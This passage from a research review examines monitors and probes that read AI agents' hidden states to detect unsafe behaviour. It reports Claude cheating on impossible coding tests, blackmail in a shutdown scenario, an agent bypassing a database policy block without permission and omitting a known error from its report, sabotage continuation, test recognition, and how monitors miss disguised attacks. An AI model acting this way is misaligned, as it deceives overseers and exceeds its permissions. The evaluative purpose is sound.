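Jiao and Anderson also make a comparison that the command-line study lacked, with a text classifier trained on the same labels. They fine-tuned all of Qwen3-4B to answer "safe" or "unsafe", and it reached a mean of 84.2, above the linear probe's 80.7 and slightly below the multi-layer readout's 86.2. On TraceSafe it scored 89.6, compared with 77.5 for the probe. So a model can express these distinctions in its output after suitable training. The probe's practical advantage is that it takes little compute, since it has only 5,121 trainable parameters and adds almost nothing to the time needed to read the text.

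TACIT never reads the monitored agent's activations. The OpenAgentSafety trajectories come from five other agents, including GPT-4o and o3-mini. When trained on that benchmark, the probe still beat every guard on it by more than 24 points, so some of the evidence of unsafe behaviour must be in the transcripts.

The AgentDojo data could support the test with X and Y. Jiao and Anderson collected these trajectories by running Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B as agents, and the same two models later served as TACIT's readers. The published scores combine both agents' trajectories. Separating the trajectories by agent and training a probe for each combination of agent and reader would show whether either model reads its own behaviour better. A test of prediction would have to use only readings taken before the unsafe action.

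Jiao and Anderson applied TACIT to partial trajectories in two examples. In one, a patient asks an agent to optimise the settings of a neural implant using recent feedback, and the agent changes the settings without permission. TACIT's score was 0.81 after the patient's request, before the agent had done anything. It fell to 0.63 when the feedback arrived and rose to 0.90 when the agent changed the settings. The first score can't reflect the unauthorised change, and Jiao and Anderson acknowledge that a monitor with a fixed threshold would have stopped the agent because of the patient's request.

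### Learning to forecast from whole-trajectory labels

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TRACES*, designed an observer specifically for partial trajectories. (This team is separate from the one that built MT-AgentRisk.) After each action, TRACES estimates the probability that the complete trajectory will count as unsafe:

$$q_t=P(y=1\mid x_1,\dots,x_t),$$

where $y$ is the label of the whole trajectory and $x_1,\dots,x_t$ are features from the steps so far. TRACES computes the estimate as follows:

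1. Qwen3-4B or Llama-3.1-8B reads the trajectory, and TRACES takes a late-layer hidden state $h_t$ at each action.
2. A small encoder compresses $h_t$ to 256 numbers and compares them with eight learned patterns, which the team calls mechanisms.
3. TRACES joins these comparisons to a compressed copy of $h_t$, giving the features $x_t$, and adds the change since the previous step, $x_t-x_{t-1}$.
4. A gated recurrent unit (GRU), a small network with a memory, combines the new features with what it has kept from earlier steps and produces $q_t$.

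In simplified form, the GRU updates its memory $r_t$ by

$$r_t=(1-k_t)\,r_{t-1}+k_t\,\tilde r_t,$$

where $\tilde r_t$ is the proposed new content and the gate $k_t$, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old memory to replace. TRACES therefore does have a risk state that persists and changes across steps, but this state belongs to the monitor. The agent has no access to it.

The eight patterns come from training without safety labels. Li and colleagues examined the steps in ATBench that matched each pattern most strongly. One pattern corresponded to tools returning irrelevant web pages while the agent carried on with its analysis, and 96.7% of its strongest matches came from unsafe trajectories. Careless use of bad data can be unsafe, but the pattern might also reflect how the benchmark's creators simulated failing tools. Used alone, the patterns distinguished unsafe from safe trajectories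 only slightly better than chance before the trajectories ended.

Training uses only the whole-trajectory labels. The score at every step of a safe trajectory should be low. For unsafe trajectories, the training puts little weight on early steps and more on later ones:

$$w_t=\left[\frac{t/T-\rho}{1-\rho}\right]_+^{\gamma},$$

where $T$ is the number of steps, $\rho$ sets when the weight starts to rise, $\gamma$ sets how sharply it rises, and negative values become zero. An additional ranking loss applies to pairs of steps in unsafe trajectories. With $\ell$ for the score before the sigmoid and $m$ for a margin, it is

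$$\max(0,\;m-\ell_{\text{late}}+\ell_{\text{early}}).$$

If the early score is 2, the later one is 1.5 and the margin is 0.5, the loss is 1. The loss is zero only when the later score is at least 2.5. Training therefore rewards scores that rise during unsafe trajectories, even if the dangerous moment came early and the remaining steps were harmless.

The weights can make a score rise even when the evidence stays the same. Suppose a five-step task has $\rho=0.2$ and $\gamma=1$, and at every step exactly half of the trajectories with this evidence turn out unsafe. If $v_t$ is the weight of an unsafe example relative to a safe one in this part of the loss, a score of $v_t/(1+v_t)$ minimises that part.

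| Step | $w_t$ | $v_t$ | Best score | True probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 0.60 | 0.5 |

A separate loss controls the final step. TRACES has no advance information about a task's length, so the real effect is probably weaker. But its early scores should still tend to be too low to treat as probabilities, and part of any later rise may just reflect the number of steps.

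### How early the warnings come

ATBench gives the cleanest comparison because its trajectories are fairly long and half of them are unsafe. Early detection is the share of unsafe trajectories flagged before the final step. Early separation, which the team calls EAUPC, is the average AUROC after 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the steps.

| Monitor | Accuracy, full trajectory | Unsafe trajectories flagged at the end | Early detection | Early separation |
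|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRACES, Qwen3-4B | 83.0% | 93.9% | 47.5% | 0.822 |
| TRACES, Llama-3.1-8B | 85.5% | 91.9% | 41.4% | 0.779 |
| AgentDoG, Llama-3.1-8B | 82.5% | 73.7% | 54.5% | 0.629 |
| Qwen3-4B as a judge | 49.5% | 100% | 53.7% | 0.500 |

With Llama as its observer, TRACES flagged 91.9% of unsafe trajectories by the end but only 41.4% before the last step. For about half of the unsafe trajectories, the warning came only once the agent had finished. The early-detection rate does not count false alarms, and Qwen3-4B, used as a judge, scored well on it despite calling every complete trajectory unsafe. About 76% of TRACES's early alarms with Llama were correct, which implies false alarms on roughly 13 of the 101 safe trajectories.

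The higher early separation is the stronger result, although the comparison favours TRACES because this version of AgentDoG was trained only on complete trajectories, while TRACES was also trained on partial ones. A text classifier trained on the same partial trajectories would be a fairer comparison. On complete trajectories, which both were trained on, the Llama versions differed by only 3 percentage points, or about six trajectories in 200.

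Early separation also can't show whether risk becomes easier to read as a task proceeds, because it is an average. AUROCs of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 give the same result as four AUROCs of 0.75. In short tasks, some of the "early" readings aren't early, because the team rounds the number of steps up. For example, 80% of a four-step task is 3.2 steps, which rounds up to all four. This matters most for ASSEBench, where trajectories average only five or six turns and TRACES achieved its highest early separation, 0.969 on the security tasks.

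The ASSEBench accuracies have another problem. If a monitor finds a share $r$ of unsafe trajectories and has an overall error rate $e$, the share of unsafe trajectories in the test set must be

$$\pi=\frac{e\,F_1}{2r(1-F_1)}.$$

For the safety tasks, AgentDoG's published results imply that about 55% of the test trajectories were unsafe, while those of TRACES imply about 70%, so the two monitors don't seem to have been tested on the same mixture. The share of unsafe trajectories also affects how to interpret a transfer test in which Li and colleagues trained TRACES on ATBench and applied it to ASSEBench's safety tasks. TRACES classified 69.3% of trajectories correctly, but the published figures imply that labelling every trajectory unsafe would have been right on about 68%. Early separation was 0.627, so some information carried over.

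The GRU's memory improved early separation only slightly on ATBench with Llama, where the full system reached 0.779 and a version that scored each step independently reached 0.761. Each hidden state already depends on the earlier text, so a separate memory may add little. The gap was larger on ASSEBench's safety tasks, at 0.803 with the memory and 0.649 without it.

### A changing score and an unchanged agent

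A forecast can change a great deal while its subject stays the same. Suppose 20% of an agent's tasks end unsafely. The agent then asks for an access token, which happens in 60% of unsafe tasks and 20% of safe ones. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an unsafe ending becomes

$$\frac{0.2\times0.6}{0.2\times0.6+0.8\times0.2}\approx 0.43.$$

If the agent next opens a payment page, which is four times as likely in unsafe tasks as in safe ones whatever happened before, the probability rises to 0.75. The agent may have followed the same plan from the beginning, in which case the probability rose only because the observer had read more.

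In one example from TRACES, the score jumps when an agent records people's contact details in a customer database, four steps before it creates a $129.99 purchase without permission. The database entry makes later trouble more likely, but it doesn't show that the agent was already moving towards the purchase. In another example, an agent verifies an invoice and its payee before sending a payment reminder. The score rises sharply after the payee check, even though the check makes the task safer. Li and colleagues suggest that financial language and the use of an access token caused the false alarm.

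A third example tests accumulation more directly. A user tells an agent to ignore credit limits and carry out a long series of expensive operations, and the agent starts to do so. No single step is especially dangerous; the danger is that the costs add up. The score stays low throughout, even though TRACES carries information from step to step.

Because ATBench labels only complete trajectories, it can't show whether a score rises at the right moment. A researcher could test this by stopping an agent at many points and running 50 randomly sampled continuations, or branches, from each. The share of branches in which the agent does harm before the task ends would measure the risk at that point. The researcher could then compare how well the agent's hidden states and an observer model's hidden states predict that risk on new tasks. If the agent's did better, and each model's hidden states predicted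 risk better on its own branches than on another model's, the agent's hidden states would contain information about its coming choices that the observer had failed to recover from the transcript.

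## Internal readings from frontier models in long contexts and agent tasks

Two developers have published internal readings from their own closed models. Google DeepMind reports error rates for probes on very long inputs to Gemini, and Anthropic reports readings from Claude during agent tasks. Neither company set out to measure an internal risk state, so each result is relevant to only some of the six tests for such a state.

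### Probes trained on short inputs and tested on long ones

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read Gemini 2.5 Flash's hidden states from one middle layer at every input token and combine them into a single score. The short attack prompts had fewer than 10,000 tokens, while the long test inputs had around 900,000. To make the long inputs, the team placed a short request before, after or between whole code repositories.

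The simplest probe averages the scores of all the tokens. It missed 13.69% of short attacks and 99.13% of long ones, because a short request has almost no effect on an average over 900,000 tokens. An attention probe gives some tokens more weight than others. With a single set of weights, its score is

$$f=\frac{\sum_j e^{\,q\cdot y_j}\,(v\cdot y_j)}{\sum_j e^{\,q\cdot y_j}},$$

where $y_j$ is a processed version of the hidden state at token $j$, and the probe learns both $v$, which gives the token's score, and $q$, which sets its weight. This reduces the dilution but doesn't prevent it. Suppose 100 harmful tokens have $q\cdot y_j=5$ and all other tokens have 0, so that each harmful token counts about 148 times as much as any other. Among 100 other tokens, the harmful ones get 99% of the total weight. Among 900,000, they get 1.6%. The attention probe missed 87.88% of long attacks.

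Taking the highest token score avoids dilution but raises false alarms. In Doda's tests, one probe of this type flagged 82.14% of harmless long inputs. As a compromise, the team selected a probe that computes a weighted average within every window of ten tokens and takes the highest of these averages.

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long inputs flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Harmless multi-turn security conversations flagged |
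|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average of all tokens | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% | 63.32% | 8.20% |
| Linear, highest running average | 11.37% | 1.73% | 13.55% | 5.41% | 75.41% |
| Attention | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% | 35.91% | 3.28% |
| Attention, also trained on long inputs | 9.40% | 1.34% | 1.17% | 29.34% | 4.92% |
| Attention, highest ten-token window (selected) | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% | 26.25% | 11.48% |
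| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading the text | 8.58% | 6.06% | 0.7% | 13.51% | 19.67% |

The selected probe saw no long inputs in training, so its success on them comes from how it combines tokens. That success is good evidence of transfer, because it means the hidden states of a harmful request remain recognisable among hundreds of thousands of tokens of code. Training an attention probe on long inputs worked about as well but cost 22 times as much, partly because the activations don't fit in the training chips' memory.

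Conversations were harder to classify. The multi-turn attacks begin with harmless or ambiguous questions and become openly malicious over several turns. The selected probe missed them about three times as often as short attacks, even though its training data included such conversations. All the probes in the table had this kind of training data, so the comparison doesn't show how much it helped. The running-average probe missed few multi-turn attacks but flagged three quarters of the harmless conversations. There also seem to be few harmless conversations, since every published rate for them matches a whole number out of 61. The selected probe's 11.48% would then be seven conversations and Gemini's 19.67% would be twelve.

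Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a separate text classifier, missed about half as many multi-turn attacks as the selected probe, although it raised more false alarms in this study. A text monitor is therefore a strong alternative to a probe where harm builds up over turns. Kramár and colleagues recommend combining the two, using the probe for clear cases and Gemini for uncertain ones. Sending 8% of inputs to Gemini gave a lower overall error than either classifier alone, though the error bars are wide. Google has used the findings to deploy probes in its public Gemini products. However, the selected probe missed 42.46% of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had disguised by rewriting them as stories.

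Each long input contains a single request surrounded by code, rather than an agent trajectory, and a probe scores it once, before Gemini replies. The results show that the probes transfer to longer inputs. The study didn't test how their scores change across steps, whether they could flag a task partway through, or whether Gemini uses the information they detect.

### Emotion vectors in Claude

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) tracked Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations through agent tasks, but they measured emotion concepts instead of risk. For each of 171 emotions, they had the model write stories about characters who experience it, averaged the hidden states over those stories, and subtracted the average across all emotions. They then removed the directions along which activations varied most in neutral text, much as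 Wang and colleagues removed benign drift. This gave one vector for each emotion word, such as "desperate" or "calm". A strong reading shows that the concept is relevant to the text at that point, but it does not show that the model feels anything.

The readings depend on earlier words as well as the current ones. In one pair of prompts, a user says that their marriage has been either "hard" or "good" lately, then describes an anniversary party in the same words. In late layers, the "happy" reading stayed higher after "good" throughout the shared text, and the difference was large at the last token before the reply. In another pair, a user cheerfully reports that their pain has gone after taking 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams of the painkiller Tylenol. The "terrified" reading was higher for the larger, dangerous dose. These comparisons vary an earlier word and keep the later ones constant, as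 the first of the six tests requires. But they use single messages, and a fear-related reading that rises when a user reports an overdose is not yet a measure of how close an agent is to causing harm.

The team also looked for an emotional state that persists after the conversation changes topic. They trained a probe to identify a character's emotion from dialogues in which the character sometimes hid it or talked about something else. On new dialogues of the same kinds, the probe chose correctly among 15 emotions 39 to 83% of the time, compared with 6.7% for guessing. But on ordinary documents it responded most strongly to passages with little emotional content, so it had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues. The emotion vectors mostly reflect what is relevant to the next few words, and attention can retrieve earlier emotional information when it is needed.

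### Failed tests and a cheating solution

The most relevant run comes from a coding task whose tests no honest solution could pass. Claude had to write a function that sums a list of numbers, and one test required it to sum 100,000 numbers in under 0.0001 seconds, but Python's built-in function was too slow. In the illustrated run, Claude eventually noticed that the numbers in the test lists were evenly spaced, so a simple formula could give each sum without adding the numbers. It wrote code that used the formula, and the code passed the tests but defeated their purpose.

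| Stage of the run | "Desperate" reading |
|---|---|
| Reads the task and proposes the built-in function | Low and stable |
| First failed test | Rises |
| Second attempt | Spikes where Claude complains about the time limit |
| After the second failure | Stays high |
| Considers exploiting the test lists | Rises most sharply |
| The tests pass | Falls |
| Runs the tests again to check | Partly returns |
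| Finishes | Falls again |

These readings come from the acting model and change over successive attempts, rising before the model cheats. However, they come from one illustrative transcript of a run that ended in cheating. The failed tests and Claude's complaints are also in the text, so a text monitor could notice the same pressure. Claude cheated in 30% of runs on this task without steering, so researchers could compare runs that cheated with runs that stopped honestly after the same number of failures. If the reading were equally high in both, it would reflect failure rather than the coming misconduct. This comparison would require raw values, because the plots scale the readings separately for each transcript.

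The "desperate" reading drops once the tests pass, even though the cheating code is in place and the user is about to receive it. A risk score should stay high until the agent removes the code or tells the user what it did, so this drop is the clearest evidence that the reading doesn't measure risk.

Strong readings also occur without misconduct. In a session with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the "desperate" reading rose when the model noted that it had used 501,000 tokens and still had work to do. The "angry" reading was high while the model considered a request, which it later refused, to get young, low-income players of a mobile game to spend more. Sofroniew and colleagues found these examples by ranking transcripts from over 6,000 evaluation scenarios and examining the fifty with the highest average reading for each emotion, so the examples don't show what share of strong readings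 occur in situations like these.

The concept a reading tracks can also apply to someone other than the agent. In a blackmail test, the "desperate" reading rose sharply when the model processed an email in which an executive begged a colleague to keep his affair secret.

### Steering towards and away from misconduct

The evidence for a causal effect is stronger. Across seven impossible coding tasks, the team added the "desperate" vector at strengths from −0.1 to +0.1 of the typical length of a hidden state. Cheating rose from about 5% to about 70% over that range, while with the "calm" vector it fell from about 65% to about 10%.

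They ran a similar experiment on the blackmail test, where an agent learns from company emails that it will soon be replaced by a new system and that the executive in charge is having an affair. They used an earlier snapshot of the model because the final one recognised the test so often that it never blackmailed anyone. The table gives results for the list-summing task and one version of the blackmail test.

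| Steering | Runs that cheated, list task | Runs with blackmail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 22% |
| "Desperate", +0.05 | 100% | 72% |
| "Desperate", −0.05 | 0% | 0% |
| "Calm", +0.05 | 0% | 0% |
| "Calm", −0.05 | 100% | 66% |

For both vectors, steering by equal amounts in opposite directions had opposite effects. If steering worked only by disturbing the model, the effects should have been similar, so this result is more convincing than experiments that compare steering in one direction with no steering. In one run steered towards "desperate", the model cheated without any visible sign of desperation in its text, whereas steering away from "calm" produced outbursts in capital letters.

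The effects of other vectors show that no single emotion is a reliable measure of risk. Adding either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail. Subtracting "nervous" increased it, and the model then justified the blackmail confidently and with few moral reservations. Strong steering towards "angry" reduced blackmail only because the agent told the whole company about the affair instead. A monitor that tracked only desperation could miss both the blackmail linked to reduced nervousness and the disclosure linked to anger.

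Steering also doesn't reproduce the coding transcript, because the team chose the size of the push, whereas the reading in the transcript rose by itself after failed tests. To test whether that rise contributes to cheating, they could let a run proceed normally until the first failure, then hold the reading at its level before the failure and see whether the model cheats less often.

The team wrote six versions of the blackmail test and ran each 50 times. Versions with a higher "desperate" reading before Claude began its reply tended to produce more blackmail. All 50 runs of a version have the same reading at that point, so it can't predict which of them will end in blackmail. The comparison has only six independent data points, and someone who read the six prompts might have predicted the ranking too.

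### Activations put into words

Anthropic's *System Card* (July 2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes a different way to read agent episodes, using a natural language autoencoder. The autoencoder includes a model that turns the activations at each token into a short text description. Anthropic gave these descriptions and transcripts to another Claude model and asked it to find places where the descriptions conflicted with the agent's stated reasoning or included something the agent had not expressed.

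In one task, the agent auditing expenses noticed that two overlapping rules would count the same receipt twice. In its visible reasoning, it planned to include both charges and mention the overlap. At the same tokens, the descriptions included "maybe the grader is lenient", although neither the prompt nor the agent's output mentioned a grader. The final report gave the double-counted total and did not mention the overlap.

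In another task, a policy block stopped the agent from deleting rows in a production database. The agent considered handing the operation back to the user, then used a workaround without asking. Just before it acted, the descriptions suggested that the user had already approved the deletion, but the user had not. If the description is accurate, this is a problem for risk monitoring, because a model that wrongly represents an action as approved may also represent it as safe, so its harm reading could be low when it does damage. In other transcripts, however, the descriptions indicated that the agent correctly represented an action as destructive or beyond its instructions while taking it.

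The descriptions don't show how common any of this is. Anthropic ran the search on transcripts its monitors had already flagged as concerning, mostly from an early snapshot of the model. Claude grouped the findings into themes, and people reviewed them. Anthropic gives no rates for flagged or ordinary transcripts, so it is unclear whether a reference to a grader would be a useful warning.

The descriptions may also be wrong in detail, because the model that writes them can add something plausible that the activations don't contain. It might have supplied the imagined approval, for example, because that is a natural explanation for why an agent would go ahead. Anthropic didn't change the activations in these cases to see whether the agent would then have asked for permission, so the readings don't show a causal effect. They come from inside agent episodes, but they don't measure one quantity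 from step to step or show whether signals found in single-turn data carry over.

### What outsiders can't check

Outside testers can give a closed model tasks and examine what it does and writes. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested Opus 5 this way before its release, with full access to its chain of thought. In one test, the institute placed Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5 partway through trajectories in which the model had already begun to sabotage safety research. Opus 5 continued the sabotage in 2 of 1,482 samples (about 0.1%), compared with 13.6% for Mythos 5.

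The institute was cautious about this result because the models could distinguish its tests from real use when asked. It couldn't tell whether a model might recognise a test and behave better without saying so, and it noted some evidence that models can do this. Activations could help investigate this problem. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 includes audits run while inhibiting the model's internal representations of evaluation awareness, which can't be done with text alone.

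Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that outputs from Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which share one underlying model, expressed suspicion of being tested more often than those from any other recent Claude model. Three outside groups, the UK institute, Frontier Design and METR, tested the shared model before its release.

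Outsiders without access to the weights or activations can't repeat the steering experiments with other vectors, or measure how far the "desperate" reading rises in harmless tasks with equally many failures. They also can't check whether descriptions of unflagged transcripts contain the same references to graders and approval, or run Gemini's probe at each step of an agent's task. Even access to the released model would leave some questions open, because the blackmail results and most of the Opus 5 descriptions come from earlier snapshots.

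Outsiders can apply the same methods to open-weight models, and Kramár and colleagues include experiments on open models and public data that others can build on. Such work tests the methods but can't confirm the findings about Gemini or Claude. Developers could make more of their results checkable by publishing the outcomes and the score at every step for a complete set of runs, including harmless ones. Outsiders could then calculate false alarm rates, how much scores drift in harmless runs, and how early the warnings came. They would still have to trust the developer about where the scores came from, and someone independent would still need to work with the model itself to run the causal controls.
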